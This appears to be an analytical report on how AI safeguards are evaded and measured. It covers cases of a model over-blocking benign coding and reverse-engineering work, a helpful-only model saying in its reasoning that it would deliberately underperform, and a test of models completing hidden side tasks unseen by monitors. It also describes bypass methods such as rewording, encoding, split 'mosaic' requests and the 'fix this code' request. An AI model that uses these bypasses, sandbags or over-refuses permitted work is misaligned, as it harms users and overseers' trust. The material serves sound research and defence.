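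OpenAI's DALL·E 3 rejected prompts that named Mario or Batman, but drew both from descriptive keywords. It also used a language model to rewrite users' prompts before drawing. He et al. imitated this step on Playground, where it cut the number of recognisable characters from about 30 to 14. In their example, the rewritten prompt for Mario replaced his name with an indirect description of a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. When the researchers also told the generator to keep out the character's name and the words associated with it, the number fell to about four.

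After OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, users made many videos of well-known characters, and OpenAI soon tightened the limits. 404 Media later got recognisable results by describing a character or scrambling a title.

Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI give a broader picture of the market in March 2026. They sent 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos to 14 image models, 11 of them commercial. Prompts that included the name produced a recognisable result about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 28 per cent for prompts that left it out. Leaving out the name can help a prompt get past a block, but it lowers the success rate because the model has less information.

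Three of the commercial models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, so describing those subjects was the only way left to request them. Longer descriptions did not always help. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 29 per cent of the 30-word descriptions and 42 per cent of the 60-word ones, perhaps because the added detail made the subject easier for its safeguards to recognise. The refusal rates come from the services' error codes. The rates of recognisable results are less reliable, because they depend on the image-reading model, which was right about only two thirds of the pictures in its own trial.

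### Can any filter catch every request?

A developer might hope to close the remaining gaps with better filters. Two theoretical papers argue that some gaps will always remain.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with requests and answers that contain computer programs. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, states that no general method can decide every such question about a program's behaviour, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmless and harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is also hard on real machines.

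Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

1. A harmful text stays harmful in code if the reader can decode it.
2. The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user specifies.
3. The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Suppose that a filter must never let through anything harmful, even in code, and that it permits a text A and forbids a text B. Some reversible code swaps A and B. A user who asks for B in that code receives A and decodes it into B, so the filter should have blocked A. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text. If such a filter forbids any text, it therefore has to forbid every text.

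This standard is very demanding, because an answer can fail it for what it might mean to somebody. To write a code that swaps exactly A and B, a user would already need to know B. Real users would have to rely on a general method such as encryption, and a filter could refuse answers that look like gibberish, though this would also deny them to people with honest reasons for wanting them. The third premise also matters, because the user normally has to explain the code in the request, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together.

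Splitting a request gets around some of these limits. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a "mosaic prompt", the user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and puts them together elsewhere. Each part is permissible, so even a filter that judged every text perfectly would let it through. However, the user has to know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, a model that supplies single letters contributes nothing to the text the user spells with them. Splitting is a more serious problem when the parts are useful everyday work, as with the "fix this code" requests to Claude Fable 5.

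Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to argue that some models defeat every fast filter on requests. Their premises are different:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise the developer could use the filter as the model.
2. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through, and these vary a great deal.
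3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are coded messages that somebody can write quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation.
4. The model can spend that much computation, and will follow the instructions it finds inside.

An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. An ordinary prompt can be worded in many ways, so the attacker encodes the puzzle in the choice of words, and the result reads like a harmless prompt. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the request. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one without solving the puzzle.

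The proof shows that such a model is possible if time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally assume. It does not show that any product on sale behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. A second theorem covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it also relies on a specially constructed model and standard of harm.

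Both papers count against an assurance that no wording will ever get past a filter, but neither shows how often rewording will work on a particular product. The proof about time-lock puzzles also does not rule out safeguards inside the model, where the computation that opens the puzzle happens.

### Making success rare and costly

Few safeguards outside AI are perfect either, and a lock is still useful if it makes burglary slow and risky. Glukhov and colleagues agree, and they want developers to treat harmful output as a computer security problem. Security specialists often have to manage problems they cannot solve, for example by restricting what untrusted users can reach and monitoring what they do.

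The measurements partly support this reply, because the same rewording succeeds far more often with some companies' models than with others'. DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers to the converted poems 72.04 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 8.71 per cent and Anthropic's 5.24 per cent. In the later test with other styles, Anthropic had the lowest rate, 16.73 per cent, while several companies had rates above 65 per cent. Developers can evidently do a good deal to counter rewording, although Anthropic's models also did much worse with the new styles than with plain requests.

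Developers can also put several safeguards in a row. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," an Anthropic spokeswoman said in the article the Irish Times carried. If one in ten reworded requests gets past the first check, and one in ten of those gets past the next, only one in a hundred succeeds. But someone who tries a hundred versions has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. That chance is higher if a wording that gets past one check tends to get past the next.

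Further attempts can take very little effort. Golchin and Wetter let GPT-5.1 revise its failed requests automatically, and by the third version the average success rate on AdvBench reached 96.47 per cent. Companies try to make repeated attempts harder by watching for suspicious activity and banning accounts. This works best against people who need many attempts or a long series of answers, such as somebody using a model throughout an attack on a computer network. It offers much less protection to a woman whose photo somebody has uploaded to an image generator, because a single success is enough to harm her.

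## When a blocked task is also a permitted one: Claude Fable 5

Few people have an honest reason to ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photo, so a filter that stopped every such request would hinder legitimate users very little. Software security is harder to filter. Programmers have to find a vulnerability, a flaw that could let an attacker into a system, before they can repair it, and attackers have to find it too. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a block on cybersecurity work but also promoted it as an exceptional programmer. Within days, researchers at Amazon got past the block with a request that any programmer might make.

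### The promise of 9 June

"Mythos-class" models excel at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so from April Anthropic limited the first one to a small group of cyberdefenders and makers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 for Glasswing members and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 for the public.

Anthropic described an interface-level block, and so does Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), although its headline suggests that the model itself lacks cyber skills.

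Anthropic's claims varied in strength. In its launch post, it wrote that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer whenever Fable 5's classifiers detected a request "related to cybersecurity", which could include much ordinary programming. Elsewhere in the post, it said the classifiers covered exploitation and other offensive tasks. It reported that the classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking evaluations, and noted that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. An outside partner had also sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

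Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch. It was therefore fairly open about the failure rate and its testers' effort. It was much less clear about which behaviour it had ruled out, and the dispute that followed was mostly about this lack of clarity.

### From "review" to "fix"

The fullest account of Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security and to whom Anthropic had privately shown the report. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they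 then asked the models to fix the code, Fable 5 complied, and the researchers turned the output into scripts through several manual steps.

The second request is close to an indirect description, because it gives the purpose (sound code) but omits the search for flaws that has to come first. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process to learn where the flaws are. Anyone who has both the original and the repaired code can see what the model changed.

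Moussouris describes the resulting scripts as tests of the patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Both could be describing the same script, because a good test of a security patch often attempts the attack, which should succeed on the old code and fail on the new. The accounts also differ on who did the work. Moussouris stresses the researchers' manual steps, while Anthropic attributes the demonstration to the model. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so other outsiders could not check which description was more accurate.

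### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order placing both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

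The order seems to have been intended to make the model unavailable. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei said the order meant the model could not stay available.

How the finding reached the government is less certain. Kahn reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised it in a call to the White House. The Financial Times, as thezvi quotes it, reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about advanced models.

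The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier.

### Was the assurance false?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made most of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He added that Anthropic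 had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Sacks was right that only safeguards separate the two products. Thezvi, who thinks the order was a serious mistake, offers a stronger version of the argument: if a bear gets out of its cage and only eats some flowers, the worrying part is that it got out. But unlike a cage, a classifier can miss one kind of request and still stop the others. Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock the ability Mythos is best known for, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack without human help. The evidence supports Sacks's claim that a request had got past the block, but it does not show that the request gave anyone a cyberweapon.

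Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the results unremarkable. After more testing, it reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. About 100 security professionals had already argued in an open letter, which Kahn quotes, that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

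The comparison is good evidence that an attacker would have gained little from these answers. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding flaws that a small model can also find does not show what Fable 5 would find in harder code. Thezvi proposes testing the technique on real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit the software using Fable 5 and the "fix" request, while others tried with the weaker models. If the people using Fable 5 did no better, the government's fear would look unfounded, at least for this technique.

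Comparing the model with weaker ones helps show how much harm a failed block could do, but even a perfect comparison would not show whether the developer's assurance was true. If a developer says its image generator no longer draws giraffes, and it draws one, the assurance is false even if other generators draw giraffes too.

Moussouris denies that there was a failure. She argues that fixing a file, explaining the fix and writing a test for it is the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders, and that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. On this view, Anthropic either never promised to block such work or should not have promised to. Her argument is weakest on the first request, when the same people asked Fable 5 to review the same code, presumably for the same purpose, and it refused. The classifiers were inconsistent, because either the work was legitimate and the refusal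 was a false positive, or it was dangerous and allowing the fix was a miss.

Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, although she said the company was not paying her, according to a reporter's note reproduced by Willison (2026). Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the White House saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that view has no bearing on what the Amazon researchers typed.

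Whether the assurance was false depends on which version one tests. "Without cyber capabilities" was false from the start, but that was a headline. Anthropic's sentence covered only requests that the classifiers "detect", so a missed request doesn't contradict it, but this also means it promised very little. The more meaningful claim was that the safeguards were robust enough for a general release. Testing that claim requires knowing which failures Anthropic had considered tolerable.

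### The safety margin

Anthropic says its classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, plus a safety margin of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Widening a filter to stop more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests about code are harmful. A filter that stops 90 of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the rest blocks 999 harmless ones. If the developer widens it until it stops 99 harmful requests and 5 per cent of the rest, it blocks 4,995 harmless ones. That is 444 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one. The tradeoff might be justified if the nine additional harmful requests were for help attacking hospitals, but it might not be if any free model would have given the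 same help.

The margin also changes how Anthropic classifies jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer within the margin, or slightly into the ambiguous area, but does not reach the harmful core. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor.

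This is a reasonable way to build a filter, but it makes the filter hard to test from outside. A tester can see that Fable 5 refused one request and fulfilled another, but not whether the second was in the margin. Unless the developer has said beforehand where the margin ends, it can later claim that any embarrassing success fell within it. Anthropic warned at launch that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, but it published the detailed boundaries only after the relaunch.

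### Four categories of cyber use

Those boundaries appeared in early July in a document that sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. Anthropic says that they describe what the classifiers are intended to do and may change.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
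| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
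| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known vulnerabilities, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders benefit. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. Anthropic blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders.

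Finding a vulnerability can belong to either of the middle categories, depending on whether other models could have found it too. A classifier can't easily determine this from a request to check some code, because the answer depends on what is wrong with the code. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Requests to fix code are hard to classify too, because fixing a simple flaw is benign, but fixing a flaw that only Fable 5 could find would disclose what Anthropic wants to withhold.

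By this list, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was permitted or in the margin, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The exploit demonstration fits those categories less well. Anthropic's list makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for exploits, and according to the document, Fable 5 blocks automatic exploit generation. If the model wrote a working exploit, it did something Anthropic intends to block, even if Haiku 4.5 could easily have done the same. If the script was only a test for a patch, it was probably benign. The dispute over this script therefore matters more to whether the assurance is true than the longer dispute over "fix this code".

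The demonstration counts as a small failure under both the July list and the launch post, which had also named exploitation as something the classifiers covered. The launch post matters here because it would be somewhat unfair to judge a promise made on 9 June by a list from July.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure the jailbreak's severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, noted on 26 June that the severity was still contested two weeks after the order. In its July document, Anthropic proposed a scale for such cases, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic did not name OpenAI among those partners.

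The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. Output that helps experts scores higher than output that helps only novices, and output that an expert has to sort through for the few useful parts scores lower.
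2. Breadth: how many targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero.

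The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which people can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair was possible, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, and no other tool could have done so, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that led a model to do the same thing today would provide no gain and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

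Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of the company's other examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

By the same logic, Amazon's finding would probably start at CJS-0. Although anyone could type the request and newspapers had printed it, Anthropic found that weaker models produced everything in the report. The rating would then depend heavily on which code the researchers happened to choose. A jailbreak tried only on easy code shows no capability gain even if it would work on hard code, so a low score may reflect too little elicitation. An assessor could raise the level on suspicion, but the scale does not require anyone to test the jailbreak on harder code.

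Another difficulty is that the baseline moves. As more models become able to write exploits, the same jailbreak will get a lower score, even though the world may be more dangerous by then. That is sensible for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one model would achieve little if ten others gave the same answer. But the public can't use the score to judge whether the company kept its word, because a CJS-0 jailbreak can break a promise and a CJS-4 jailbreak may fall outside a narrow one.

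CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how widely people can reproduce the technique. Three of these roughly match Anthropic's. Depth, which has no direct equivalent, measures whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This measure would have been useful in June, because the fear was of autonomous attacks, but people did several of the steps by hand in the process Moussouris describes.

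Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposed jailbreak scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The newsletter argues that organisations misused those ratings by repairing flaws in order of theoretical severity, without checking whether attackers were exploiting them or could reach the affected machines. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter also expresses doubt that outsiders will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates.

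### The price of a wider filter

Fable 5 returned with a classifier that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not cover other wordings, and Anthropic's post does not give the number of attempts behind it. Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber reported this as independent verification of the 99 per cent figure, which Anthropic had not claimed.

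Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for the exact technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic conceded that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, tasks its own list calls benign, but did not say how much more often. At launch, it had reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, but this average includes people planning holidays or writing essays. Security engineers must have met the block far more often. According to the open letter, people in the profession were joking about the original safeguards on launch day, and Resilient Cyber's writer was switched to Opus 4.8 just for asking Fable 5 about jailbreak research.

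Such over-blocking need not be permanent. In biology, Anthropic had accepted a high number of false positives at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it cut those blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection, and a more accurate classifier could avoid them without allowing more harm. But somebody has to repeat the attacks to check that the safeguards are equally strong, because a count of blocked requests can't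 show this.

Complaints about blocks on harmless work continued in the autumn, but about a different product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported on 31 October that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and of the model Opus 5.5 could no longer get help with innocuous reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Some of these users were game developers working on their own projects. Users blamed a written rule that allegedly bars the model from recreating a specific existing game, apparently to curb a flood of cloned titles.

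These are individual complaints with no overall count, and they do not show that Fable 5's cyber classifiers were at fault. Anthropic's July list puts game modding outside the scope of those classifiers and treats reverse engineering malware as benign. But the difficulty is much the same, because a developer moving an old game to a new console needs the same analysis of the same kind of file as a thief copying somebody else's game.

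Developers can reduce the conflict by letting more requests through and looking for misuse afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude for a short assessment of whether the conversation was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A false alarm under this method is much less of a problem for an honest user than a blocked answer would be.

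The method also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Zhang and colleagues do not link this misuse to the "fix" technique, but it shows that a low number of known failures partly reflects how hard a company has looked. Monitoring is also limited because the user already has the answer by the time a reviewer sees the conversation.

The other way is to decide by who is asking. Anthropic writes that legitimate penetration testing differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A request contains little reliable evidence of either, since an attacker can claim to be a defender. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program and give more defenders access to the less restricted model. Verified users would then have less need to get past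 Fable 5's classifiers, but an unpaid volunteer who maintains open-source software may find it harder to qualify than a bank's security team would.

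## Whether the capability is still there behind the block

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic can offer verified defenders stronger cyber capabilities without building anything new. Someone who tested only Fable 5 could not have learned this from its refusals, because a refusal can have several different causes and shows only that the product did not do something on one occasion.

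### Five explanations for a failed request

Suppose a tester asks the image generator for a giraffe and doesn't get a proper one. The model may be unable to draw one, or the cause may be a trained refusal, a filter or a switch to a weaker model. The developer may also have secretly made the picture worse, for example by giving the giraffe a short neck. Unless the model is unable to draw giraffes, the capability is still there.

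| Explanation | What the tester sees | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Poor attempts on every surface | The failure persists after retraining on a few examples |
| The model declines | Refusals in varying words | A version without the trained refusals succeeds |
| A filter stopped it | A fixed message or an error code | The developer's logs, or a test with the filter off |
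| Another model answered | A weaker answer, perhaps with a notice | The model's name in the data that comes with the answer |
| The developer quietly made the answer worse | A weaker answer and nothing else | An unrestricted copy of the same model does better |

Rerouting to another model is easy to detect if the developer signals it and the tester saves those signals along with the text of the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes notices in the apps, stop reasons on the API, and interfaces that always switch models and log an event.

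Switching models also affects scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 82.7 per cent. In 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work. The error is small here because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these tasks, but it would be much larger if the second model were much weaker.

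A score like this can also go out of date without a new model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes any result obtained while the classifiers are on as a moving target, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

### How many refusals come from the filter?

When a product has both a filter and a model trained to refuse, people often credit the filter with every refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how misleading this assumption can be. They placed a guardrail, a classifier that checks each request, in front of two open models that accept text and pictures, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so the researchers counted the guardrail's blocks by searching for that exact message. They used another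 AI model to identify refusals written by the two models themselves.

For each combination of model and disguise, they sent 100 harmful requests and varied what the guardrail could read:

- **The request was in a picture.** The guardrail, WildGuard, reads only text, and the text was a harmless placeholder. It blocked nothing, so its share of the refusals was 0 per cent.
- **The request was in the text, disguised as a programming or logic exercise.** WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models declined another 34 to 44, so its share was 41 to 45 per cent.
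- **The model received the disguised text, but WildGuard received the original request.** WildGuard blocked 98 and the models declined about one, so its share was 99 per cent.

The last arrangement, in which the guardrail is given the original request, cannot occur in a real product because an attacker would send only the disguised one. It can occur in research because some test collections store the two requests side by side, and a program can easily pass the wrong one to the guardrail. Attacks succeeded 25 to 48 per cent of the time when WildGuard was given what the attacker had sent, but only 1 per cent of the time when it was given the original. A developer who relied on the lower figure would overstate how well the guardrail protects customers.

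Another comparison shows how a model's own refusals can make a useless filter look effective. The researchers sent undisguised requests as pictures and compared WildGuard, which reads only text, with a guardrail that can read images. When the model was InternVL3-8B, the system refused 91 out of 100 requests with WildGuard and all 100 with the image-reading guardrail. But none of the 91 refusals came from WildGuard, while 99 of the 100 came from the image-reading guardrail. Pixtral-12B is much more willing to answer such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with no guardrail, about 60 per cent with text-only guardrails, and 2 per cent with the image-reading one.

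WildGuard never received the pictures, so it blocked none of them, harmful or harmless. A tester who tried only harmful pictures might have concluded that the classifier was inaccurate and needed more training, but more training would not have helped.

A filter's share of the refusals can overstate the harm it prevents. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 disguised requests, but attacks succeeded only 9 to 20 percentage points less often than with no guardrail. The models would presumably have declined or failed at some of the blocked requests anyway.

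The people who run a guardrail know its fixed message, but outsiders usually have to infer which component refused. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hackett and Garraghan did this from error codes, response times and wording. Their method scored 0.98 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Outsiders can therefore sometimes identify the source of a refusal quite well, but if the source is a filter on requests, the model never received the request, so the refusal is not evidence of what the model can do.

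Not every test needs this distinction. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested whether 12 models would carry out office tasks that company rules forbid, and counted a block by the model's provider as the agent stopping. That makes sense for an employer who cares only whether a forbidden payment went out, but it means the safety scores can't be read as a measure of the models' own restraint.

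### Fable 5's hidden limits

For a short time, Fable 5 had safeguards that were meant to be invisible to users. Anthropic's system card described them at launch on 9 June 2026 as safeguards against "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the most advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the passage, which also said that Fable 5 would not switch to a different model.

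Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the three methods Anthropic listed: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic could alter the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it ran, or apply a small set of retrained weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

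Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the paragraph was buried in a 319-page document and that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8.

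Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its statement that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. Anthropic said hidden ones could be aimed more narrowly and would cause very few false positives. Fewer false positives benefit honest users, and Anthropic warned that these users might see more of them as it refined the visible version. But hiding safeguards from attackers also keeps testers from examining them.

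When a request is openly blocked, the tester at least knows that something intervened. But a quietly weakened answer looks like an honest attempt, so the tester will probably record it as a sign of limited ability. Repeating the test does not help, because averaging many answers removes random variation but not a deliberate handicap.

A broad test could easily miss such a limit. If it affects 0.03 per cent of requests at random, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one. But the limit might affect most of the questions in a test devoted to AI research. Fable 5 would then look weak in the subject Anthropic had restricted, and outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried about the effect on academic research, particularly because of the secrecy.

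Anthropic disclosed the policy, though few people would have found it. A developer that disclosed nothing would be much harder to catch, so some proposals rely on employees and auditors instead of tests. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed, invisible interventions, and that staff who discover a violation should feel free to report it publicly. It also proposes a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, which outsiders would later verify.

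### Comparing versions of the same model

The clearest evidence that a capability remains comes from testing a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, models received a set of known crashes in the web browser Firefox and had to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 per cent. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards on, performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers trigger and Opus 4.8 takes over. Running the Firefox test only on Fable 5 would therefore probably have shown a success rate about a tenth of the underlying model's.

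This comparison relies on Anthropic's statement that the two products share the same weights. The company has little reason to invent this, since it makes the public product look more dangerous. It also used the same arrangement again in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that evaluates advanced models, also tested an early version of Mythos 5, the less restricted product, and found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

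If a capability is blocked in one product, testers can also look for it in another that runs the same model. xAI had made one image model available everywhere Grok was offered, so pictures from the website were good evidence of what the model behind the @Grok account could draw.

Developers and their partners can also switch the safeguards off. Turning off a classifier leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so developers sometimes make a "helpful-only" version by training the model further until it stops declining harmful requests.

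Even a helpful-only model may not do its best. Anthropic had a model screen 2,440 transcripts from its capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberately poor work, and researchers read the ones it flagged. In two, a helpful-only Mythos 5 was asked to design DNA fragments that would escape DNA suppliers' checks, and it wrote in its reasoning that it intended not to try too hard. In six others, it considered refusing a task but then did it. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. That seems likely given how few cases it found, although the screening would have missed any reluctance that didn't show in the transcript.

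Poor elicitation can hide much more. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded until an automated search for better instructions raised its success rate to 9.2 per cent, with no change to its weights. Results with the safeguards off are therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and a low score may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt.

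### Retraining a model to see what returns

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built "password-locked" models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) to test how well brief retraining of an open model restores a missing capability. They trained each model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the model behaved much like one with a hidden limit, but the researchers knew its full ability.

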